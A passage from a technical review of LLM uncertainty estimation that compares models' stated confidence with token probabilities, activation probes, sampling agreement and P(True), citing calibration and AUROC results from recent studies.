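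Miao and Ungar investigated why stated confidence and accuracy differ. They studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, and estimated each model's accuracy on a question by having it answer 50 times. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from activations, to predict this accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked for a forecast.

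Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles. The sets of ten directions for each quantity were about as far apart from each other as randomly chosen sets.

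Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it when it states its confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while a probe of its activations reached 0.837. But both probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, from which they learned which features of the activations go with correct answers. The model had no such marks to learn from, so the evidence does not show that it "knows" when it is wrong.

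Accuracy and stated confidence can rise and fall together even if their directions are at right angles, because activations may tend to move along both directions at once. Miao and Ungar also measured a similarity of 0.26 between the directions when they used a different method to find them. They asked the model for a forecast before it had answered, so their results provide little evidence about the check that Kumaran and colleagues found at the end of an answer.

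They then corrected the stated figures by reading the first probe's estimate of accuracy for each question and altering the activations so that the model would state that estimate. This cut the ECE on maths problems from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The result shows that the confidence direction controls the confidence the model states. However, a developer who only wants a low ECE could use the probe's estimate directly, since the stated figure is an approximate copy of it.

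### Reasoning before the figure

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that having a model reason first didn't make its stated confidence more accurate. Results differ for newer models, which developers train to reason at length.

Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions from five collections and controlled how long it reasoned, either by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. Without reasoning, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Between 100 and 500 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, which was still far too high.

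Reasoning can also change the answer, which makes its effect on confidence harder to isolate. That effect is clearer on the factual questions, because reasoning hardly affected accuracy there.

| Questions | Average tokens written | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematical | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |

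Reasoning had the opposite effect on the token probabilities that Welch and colleagues tested. The confidence a model states can reflect doubts in its reasoning, such as the possibility that the museum is in Oxford, even when the token after "Final Answer:" is almost certain.

Podolak and Verma suspected that a model's stated confidence only summarises the alternatives considered in its reasoning. If so, a different model should be able to recover that confidence by reading the reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini list the candidate answers in DeepSeek's reasoning and then predict which one DeepSeek would give, and they used the entropy of this prediction as GPT-4o-mini's score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

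The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt also told the reader to add the correct answer to the list. If DeepSeek's reasoning never mentioned the correct answer, the list gained an extra option, which would happen almost only when DeepSeek was wrong. The extra option could raise the entropy for wrong answers and improve the reader's score. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The test shows that the reasoning contains a great deal of information about whether the answer is right, but not that DeepSeek's figure is based only on that information.

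Podolak and Verma conclude that models in general have no usable sense of their uncertainty until they have written out the alternatives. The other studies don't support this as a general rule, since Gemma 3 27B reached an AUROC of 0.71 without reasoning. DeepSeek R1-32B may be a special case because its developers trained it to reason first, so forcing it to answer immediately puts it in a situation unlike its training. In Magistral, Kumaran and colleagues found that information about the eventual rating built up during the reasoning and peaked at its last token, which is consistent with a model using its reasoning when reasoning is available.

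Miao and Ungar report a "reasoning contamination effect", in which the directions for accuracy and confidence become opposed, with a similarity of −0.63, when a single prompt asks for both a confidence rating and a solution. The effect comes from asking for both at once and is not evidence against having the model reason before it rates its confidence. The prompt asks for the rating first, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working.

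### Training models to state better figures

A developer can train a model on examples in which confidence matches accuracy, as Lin and colleagues did. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, and filed the plan and the criteria for success before collecting any results. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

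Training was limited to questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. The model always got most of the 1,107 remaining questions right, so nearly every confidence target was 95% and it had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. As a result, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points, and the plan's rules required the project to stop.

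Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, including those with wrong answers and low targets. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice at the format. Since Cacioli chose this change after seeing the failure, the result needs to be confirmed in a new test. The model also wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time, so the figures only separated answers that were probably wrong from those that were probably right. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points.

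Reinforcement learning avoids the need for target figures. The model states a confidence $q$ and receives a reward that depends on $q$ and on whether its answer is right. A common penalty is the squared gap between the two. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Used alone, this penalty would also reward a model for giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0%. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents this by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. The average reward is then $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which favours both the most likely answer and an accurate figure.

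Wang, Ma and Liu applied RLCR to Qwen3-4B. They trained one version to state a single confidence and another to state a full distribution over the answers. They tested both on two medical exams (MedQA and the harder MedXpertQA) and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

| Test | What the model states | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | One figure | 0.224 | 0.091 | 0.663 | 0.672 |
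| MedQA | Distribution | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.672 | 0.763 |
| MMLU-Pro | One figure | 0.243 | 0.174 | 0.764 | 0.668 |
| MMLU-Pro | Distribution | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| MedXpertQA | One figure | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.548 | 0.532 |
| MedXpertQA | Distribution | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.564 | 0.551 |

Calibration improved in every row. When the model stated a single figure, however, AUROC barely changed on the medical exams and fell sharply on MMLU-Pro. Wang, Luo and colleagues similarly found no gain in AUROC with Qwen3-8B. Stating a distribution led to better ranking on two of the three tests, perhaps because the model has to compare the alternatives before dividing the probability among them.

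On MedXpertQA, the hardest exam, the version that stated a distribution answered only 20% of questions correctly even after training. Its ECE was 0.451, so its stated confidence was still far too high.

The gains also don't carry over reliably to other subjects. Wang, Ma and Liu trained a model to state a single confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On new HotpotQA questions, the model reached an AUROC of 0.838 and an ECE of 0.054. On medical case reports, its AUROC was 0.646 and its ECE was 0.454. A version that stated a distribution ranked the medical answers no better, but had a lower ECE of 0.156.

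## Whether verbalised confidence tells more than the answer's probabilities

If a developer already has an answer's probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence helps only if the stated confidence improves predictions of which answers are right. This improvement, measured in bits, is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;V \mid P)$, where $Y$ is whether the answer is right, $V$ is the stated confidence, and $P$ is the model's probabilities for its possible answers.

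A score computed from an answer's token probabilities adds no information about whether the answer is correct beyond what those probabilities already provide. Verbalised confidence may add some, but isn't guaranteed to, and only tests on answers marked right or wrong can show how much.

### Why disagreement isn't enough

Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. Within each half, it states high confidence in every second answer and low confidence in the rest, so its verbalised confidence $V$ is uncorrelated with the answer's probability $P$. This could happen because the model expresses more confidence about sport than about history, although it is equally accurate on both, or because it rechecks its lower-probability answers and detects some of its mistakes.

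| Probability | Stated confidence | Share right if $V$ depends only on the topic | Share right if the model notices mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | high | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | low | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | high | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | low | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the verbalised confidence $V$ depends only on the topic, it adds no information about whether the answer is correct beyond the answer's probability $P$, however much the two differ. If the model detects mistakes in its answers, $V$ adds 0.062 bits to the 0.091 bits that $P$ provides. In that case, the AUROC is 0.70 for $P$ alone, 0.63 for $V$ alone and 0.77 for the two together.

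Two common measurements would not reveal this. The correlation between $V$ and $P$ is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Comparing the separate AUROCs would show that stated confidence is the weaker signal, so a developer might drop it even though it helps.

A comparison of separate scores is more useful when stated confidence wins. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y;V \mid P) \ge I(Y;V) - I(Y;P)$$

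so if $V$ alone is more informative than $P$ alone, $V$ must add something. The same holds for the AUROC of a single probability, provided that answers with a higher probability are right more often.

The direct test is to train one predictor of correctness on the answer's probabilities and another on the probabilities plus the verbalised confidence, then compare them on new answers. If the second predictor does better, verbalised confidence adds usable information. If it doesn't, verbalised confidence may add nothing, or the predictors may be too simple or trained on too few examples to detect what it adds.

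### How closely the two agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with listed answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The study compared this rating with the probability of the chosen answer among those listed. The correlation across questions averaged 0.135. A correlation of that size means that one score accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other.

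Token probabilities and verbalised confidence correlated more strongly (0.48) when the researchers averaged each score within each combination of model, task and prompt. This is mostly because instruction-tuned models tend to have both higher probabilities and higher verbalised confidence than base models, so the correlation doesn't help anyone decide which of a single model's answers to trust.

The agreement is weak partly because the stated scores bunch together. If a model gives a score of 9 or 10 for nearly every answer, its stated confidence can't rise and fall with the probabilities. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3–9 billion parameters typically state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Such scores often differ from the answer's probability but contain almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

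Text unrelated to the answer can also change stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text at the start of the prompt, and all three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities. Telling the models to base their stated confidence on their own output probabilities made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from a model's internal confidence to the score a user receives. If this were literally true, and stated confidence depended only on the answer's probabilities and unrelated noise, then by the data processing inequality it would add no information about whether the answer is correct. A low correlation between stated confidence and the probabilities doesn't establish this, because we would also expect one if stated confidence reflected a separate and useful check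 of the answer.

One small experiment used 16 sampled answers to each question from gpt-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model. Choosing the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy, and weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. An answer's share of the samples roughly estimates its probability, so the improvement suggests that stated confidence added information that this estimate lacked. However, the unweighted answers came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and the change of prompt could explain some of the improvement.

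Stated confidence can also be much higher than the answer's probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open models with 1–8 billion parameters on five tests, using five versions of each prompt. MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, was by far the hardest test for the five models studied most closely.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
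|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' verbalised confidence averaged 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities. On the four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better calibrated.

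These results are a strong reason not to read a small model's stated confidence as a probability. They give little evidence about whether stated confidence adds information to the answer's probabilities, because the audit measured calibration rather than how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

The audit also found that a model may not give a readable confidence at all. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave one in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test, although most other wordings worked much better. A developer who averages results over prompts could easily miss this.

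### What remains after removing the probabilities

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) comes closest to measuring what stated confidence adds to the answer's probabilities. Its design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for a reward or give up and start again.

The model first answers a question. In a separate request, it is given the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, using either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentions the final step, in which the model is given the question and answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know".

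Kumaran could therefore use the same answers to test how well each confidence score predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model later kept it. The token-based score was the probability of the chosen option, after a temperature correction fitted on separate questions.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B each answered two sets of questions without reasoning. One set had 2,000 factual questions with four options, and the other had 500 science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro. This gives eight combinations of model and test.

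The token probability predicted correctness better than the phrases or the numbers did, with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80 across the eight combinations, compared with 0.53–0.65 for the phrases and 0.51–0.68 for the numbers. The phrases predicted the decision to commit better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For the token probability, the median difference was only 0.02.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence contained only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model has a noisy estimate of whether it is right, reports that estimate as its confidence, and abstains whenever the estimate is too low. Its stated confidence would then predict whether it abstains almost perfectly, but correctness only moderately.

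To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probability could explain. For each model and test, this meant fitting a straight line

$$V = \alpha + \beta L + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the corrected token probability, and keeping the remainder $\varepsilon$. The remainder is positive when the model states more confidence than is usual for an answer with that probability. If stated confidence were only a noisy copy of the evidence in the probability, the remainder would predict neither outcome. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the token probability whatever stated confidence could explain.

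| What remains | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (phrases) without the token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability without stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted in all eight combinations whether the model would commit, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. (The supplement gives the median for the decision as 0.67, not 0.64, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The remainder of the token probability still predicted both.

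In a second, more direct test, Kumaran predicted whether answers were correct from the token probability and both kinds of stated confidence together, then calculated how much of the explained variation only one of these measures could account for. The token probability uniquely accounted for 42–87% of it, while the stated figures typically accounted for about 2%.

For these models, the information about $Y$ that verbalised confidence adds to the answer's probabilities, $I(Y;V \mid P)$, appears to be small when $Y$ is correctness and is clearly larger when $Y$ is the model's own later decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already reported that stated confidence helps predict abstention even when the token-based score is known, and that the two signals correlate at only 0.3–0.4.

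The average effect is small, but it could hide a useful effect in individual combinations of model and test, where the remainder's AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. A value of 0.40 means that answers with unusually high stated confidence, given their probability, were more often wrong. A developer could in principle treat the excess as a warning, but would first need marked answers to learn the direction of the effect, which varied between models and tests. Fitting a straight line also can't detect cases in which stated confidence helps at some probabilities and misleads at others.

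The link with the decision could arise because both requests show the model the same question and answer and ask, in different words, whether the answer is any good. A tendency to trust certain kinds of answer would affect both replies but not whether the answer is correct. However, the pattern also appeared with a neutral prompt that left out a warning to be careful, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%.

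Kumaran also found signs of the decision whether to abstain inside Gemma 4 31B before the model had been told it would have to make one. A probe of the activations at the token just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Kumaran and colleagues had found stored confidence at the corresponding position in Gemma 3. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Changing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence made the model abstain more often, so the link is at least partly causal. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

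The results are less clear for models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode on four tests of varying difficulty. Stated confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. But in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available, stated confidence also predicted correctness better than those probabilities did.

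In those four cases, stated confidence probably adds information beyond the token probability. Kumaran usually measured that probability near the end of the reasoning, by interrupting the model and asking for its current answer, and describes it as only a partial record of the model's uncertainty. Stated confidence could reflect doubts in the reasoning that this probability does not capture.

### Which probabilities?

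$I(Y;V \mid P)$ has no definite value until someone specifies $P$, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed how much this matters by testing five open instruction-tuned models (7–9 billion parameters) on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

Kim and Kang asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark (right or wrong) fixed. They calculated the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities several times, each time with different text before the answer.

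| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. This was much higher than the token score's AUROC after a bare question, but lower than its AUROC after the prompt that had produced the answer. The token score's AUROC was higher after that prompt than after the bare question in all 20 settings.

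The different text changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 settings by a margin too large to be noise, and in 13 if smaller differences are counted. Rescaling the token scores couldn't undo this, because the different text had changed the order of the answers.

A likely explanation is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a low score for the short answer mostly reflects uncertainty about wording. The instruction to give a short guess removes much of that uncertainty, and it accounted for most of the improvement. Kim and Kang, however, don't attribute the change to any single part of the prompt, because the effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits.

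Calibration was no better as a basis for comparing the two signals. The token score had an average ECE of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Stated confidence had a higher average ECE, 0.433, but which signal was better calibrated also changed in 8 settings.

Token probabilities depend on the prompt used to calculate them, so two studies could test the same model on the same questions, get the same answers and stated confidence, and still disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. A claim that one measure is better than the other therefore means little without that prompt. Differences in prompts may explain some of the conflicting results in earlier work, including the finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was better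 calibrated than sampled probabilities.

The prompt used to calculate the token score also changes what the conditional test measures. Stated confidence almost certainly adds information to a score calculated after a bare question, because stated confidence is so much better on its own. But a developer could get a better token score by calculating the probability in the original prompt, and Kim and Kang didn't test whether stated confidence adds anything to that score. The original prompt is the relevant one for a developer reading logprobs from an ordinary API response, since those logprobs are for the answer as the model wrote it after that prompt.

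The problem mainly affects free text. When Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter, the average change in AUROC fell from 0.189 to 0.043, and which signal was better never changed. But multiple-choice comparisons can depend on how ECE is calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the ECE of token probabilities in two standard ways, using either the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the total for all valid letters, and the results differed by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B on one prompt, the ECE was 0.891 using the raw probability and 0.066 using the share.

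Kim and Kang found the effect of the prompt in four larger open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to very small models. They didn't test commercial models or models that reason before answering.

To test what affects stated confidence, researchers also supplied an answer and had the model write only the confidence figure. Replacing a correct answer with a more common wording of it raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points on average. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 6 points. On questions the models had got wrong, they also stated about 4 points more confidence in their own wrong answer than in another model's. For these models, familiar wording could affect stated confidence more than correctness did.

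### Combining the two signals

If stated confidence adds information, a score that combines it with token probabilities should rank answers better than the probabilities alone. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, built such a score for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They tested five open models on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

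Their method is a logistic regression with five inputs: the token probability of the chosen option, the confidence stated in that option, how closely the two agree, the margin between the top two options, and the negative of the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more concentrated. The weights can't be negative, so a higher value on any input never lowers the combined score. A final step shifts all the scores so that their average equals the model's accuracy.

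The combined score was much better calibrated. On MMStar, one of the harder sets, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.284 for token probabilities, 0.217 for stated confidence and 0.077 for the combination. But the method is fitted to marked answers and then corrects the average, while the two separate scores were not adjusted this way. Recalibrating the token probabilities alone might have produced much of the same improvement.

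The AUROC results are a fairer test and much less impressive. For six of the models on three of the sets (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), the token probability was the better single signal in all 18 cases. Combining the signals raised the AUROC in nine cases and lowered it in the other nine, with changes from −0.045 to +0.044 and an average very close to zero. In these tests, stated confidence added little that the method could use.

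On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many professional subjects, the two signals ranked in the opposite order for at least four of the open models.

| Model | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.316 | 0.777 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.503 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Here stated confidence must have contained information that the token probability lacked, but it is less clear what that information was. When a reply omitted the confidence or ignored the required format, Dang and colleagues recorded the confidence as 50%. If the models failed to follow the format more often on questions they got wrong, the recorded confidence would have carried information about correctness even without any judgement about the answer.

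A stated confidence figure may also omit information the model had when writing it. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the digits the model could have written carry a useful signal beyond token logprobs.

Many commercial APIs return no token probabilities, so evidence from larger and newer models mostly concerns a different version of the question. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence adds to other signals available from text alone, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of difficult exam questions.

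The first of the other signals was how closely a model's reasoning converged on one of the candidate answers, measured by converting short passages of text into lists of numbers and comparing them. The second was coverage, which reflects whether a separate model, the proposer, included the right answer when asked to suggest possible answers. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without each signal for 18 combinations of model, exam and proposer.

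Coverage added information in all 18 combinations and convergence in 16, but stated confidence did so in only 6. This was a demanding test for stated confidence, because coverage appears to depend on checking the proposals against the correct answer, which no deployed system could do. The results also varied a good deal between models. On medical exam questions, Claude's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 and was the best of its three signals, while Llama's was only 0.58.

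Boubnovski Martell and colleagues recommend using stated confidence only where a test on the task shows that it adds something. A developer who has token probabilities can run that test with only a set of marked answers, the logprobs returned with them and one extra request per answer for the stated confidence.

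## Scores that fit neither description

Some confidence scores are neither calculated from the answer's own probabilities by a fixed formula nor written by the model. Whether such a score can provide information beyond the answer's probabilities depends on its inputs.

| Score | What goes into it | Can it add to the answer's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated score | The answer's probabilities and a map fitted to earlier answers | No, for a reader who knows the map |
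| Agreement among samples, semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Yes, unless the reader has the distribution over whole answers |
| P(True) | The probabilities of "True" and "False" in reply to a second question | Yes |
| Probability-weighted figure | The probabilities of the digits in a stated confidence | Yes |
| Probe | The model's activations | Yes |
| Dropout score | Probabilities from several altered runs | Yes |

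### Recalibrated scores

To recalibrate a score, a developer collects answers marked right or wrong, fits a map from the raw score to the share of answers that were right, and applies the map to the scores of new answers. Temperature scaling is the simplest method because it fits only one number.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, gives its answer a probability of 0.98 every time, and gets 80 right. The best temperature is the one that turns 0.98 into 0.80. With two options, a temperature of $T$ divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. The log-odds are 3.89 for 0.98 and 1.39 for 0.80, so $T = 3.89/1.39 = 2.8$. The same temperature turns 0.90 into 0.69 and 0.99 into 0.84. (These two figures assume that one temperature suits all scores, since every marked answer had a score of 0.98.)

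The marked answers show that this model makes about 20 mistakes in 100 answers when its probabilities imply 2, but the temperature holds no information about any particular new answer. The map from raw to rescaled probability is strictly increasing, so the AUROC stays the same, and anyone who knows the temperature can recover the raw probability.

Other maps can lose information. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing map, which is usually a step function, so all answers on one step get the same score. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, warn that binning makes the choice among tied answers effectively random.

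When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. The change depends on the probabilities of the other options, so it still gives no new information to a reader who already has the probabilities of every option.

The reordering rarely helps much in practice. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE of image classifiers but hardly improved their ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking, because the four additional networks supplied new evidence.

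Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated on several tests, but that a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on five open models with 3–8 billion parameters, using three sets of maths word problems. The study appears to be the full version of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper with a very similar abstract. On GSMHard, the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of the problems right, and the average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.622. A temperature of 2.37 reduced this to 0.091, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064. As few as 50 marked answers were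 enough for a large improvement.

The fitted maps did not transfer reliably. An isotonic map fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K, an easier set, lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but a map fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. This is probably because the GSMHard map lowers scores to suit a set where Llama is usually wrong, whereas Llama got 82% of GSM8K right. Moving a map between models could be worse, as when one fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same set by 0.458.

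A useless score can also have a low ECE after recalibration. Qwen3 4B got 93.8% of GSM8K right, and its answer-token score had an ECE of 0.062, which is exactly the gap between 93.8% accuracy and 100% confidence. Nearly every answer must therefore have had a probability close to 1. Isotonic regression cut the ECE to 0.019, but giving every answer a confidence of 94% would have done at least as well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

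### Agreement among repeated samples

A developer can also send the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Suppose ten requests for the capital of Kazakhstan produce these replies:

| Reply | Times |
|---|---|
| "Astana" | 4 |
| "The capital is Astana" | 2 |
| "Nur-Sultan" | 1 |
| "Almaty" | 3 |

Nur-Sultan was Astana's official name from 2019 to 2022, so seven of the ten replies name the same city, and the agreement score for Astana is 0.7.

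Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, summarises how widely the meanings are spread. Software first groups replies that mean the same thing, usually with a second model that checks whether each of two replies implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups' shares:

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.611$$

CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to a software library from the American healthcare company, turns this into a confidence by dividing by the logarithm of the number of replies and subtracting from 1. For ten replies, that gives $1 - 0.611/2.303 = 0.73$. (The library estimates the groups' shares from the probabilities of the replies, not from simple counts.)

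The confidence depends on how the answers are grouped. If the second model doesn't group "Nur-Sultan" with "Astana", the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the confidence drops to 0.61. With no grouping by meaning, the four wordings give a confidence of 0.44, because "Astana" and "The capital is Astana" count as different answers.

The logprobs of a single reply don't contain this information. If the developer had sent one request and received "Astana", the logprobs would give the probability of that wording, about 0.4, but not the probability of other ways of naming Astana. A list of alternative first tokens might reveal "Almaty", but such lists become less informative as answers get longer, because the number of possible replies grows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ possible replies of five tokens.

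Sampling estimates the distribution over a model's possible replies. If a reader already had that distribution, samples would add nothing, because they are random draws from it and the randomness is unrelated to whether an answer is right. When a model picks one token from a short list, the developer already has each answer's probability, and the share of samples that give an answer is only a noisy estimate of it. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final answer can be close to 1 within each run even when different runs reach different answers.

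Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In an example from CVS Health's guide, GPT-4o had to answer maths problems without showing any working. It answered 48 to a question about a 120-page book and gave the same answer in all five further samples. The right answer was 42, but a score that multiplies the answer's token probability by its similarity to the samples was 0.995.

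### P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues, who were researchers at Anthropic, defined it in their 2022 study. The software shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies. As Ma and colleagues define the score, these are then rescaled to add up to 1:

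$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.63 and "False" 0.27, P(True) is 0.70.

P(True) is computed from token probabilities, but they come from a second question, which asks the model whether its original answer is true. P(True) adds nothing for a reader who already has the probabilities of "True" and "False", but it can add information for a reader who has only the probabilities of the original answer, since two answers that each had a probability of 0.92 may get very different values of P(True). Verbalised confidence can add information in the same way. A model that replies "True" has stated a judgement in its text, and P(True) is the probability of that word before the software samples it.

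Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, maths problems and code. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. Adding more examples mostly improved calibration rather than ranking. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made it harder to identify the wrong ones, but including several of a model's own samples in the prompt before asking about one often helped considerably. In that version, the score also depends on agreement among the samples.

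Newer results vary widely between models. Ma and colleagues compared P(True) with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Both Llama models did clearly better with P(True) on all three datasets. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.055 with P(True) and 0.218 with the answer tokens. For the DeepSeek model and the two Qwen models, the difference never exceeded 0.013.

The second question also takes extra computation, because the model has to process the question and the whole answer again. Ma and colleagues tested a version that adds the true/false question to the end of the original response and reuses the computation already done. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average and had an equal or lower ECE in 10 of 15 combinations of model and problem set.

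CVS Health's guide prints the scores for GPT-4o's first five maths problems:

| Right answer | GPT-4o's answer | Score from samples and token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
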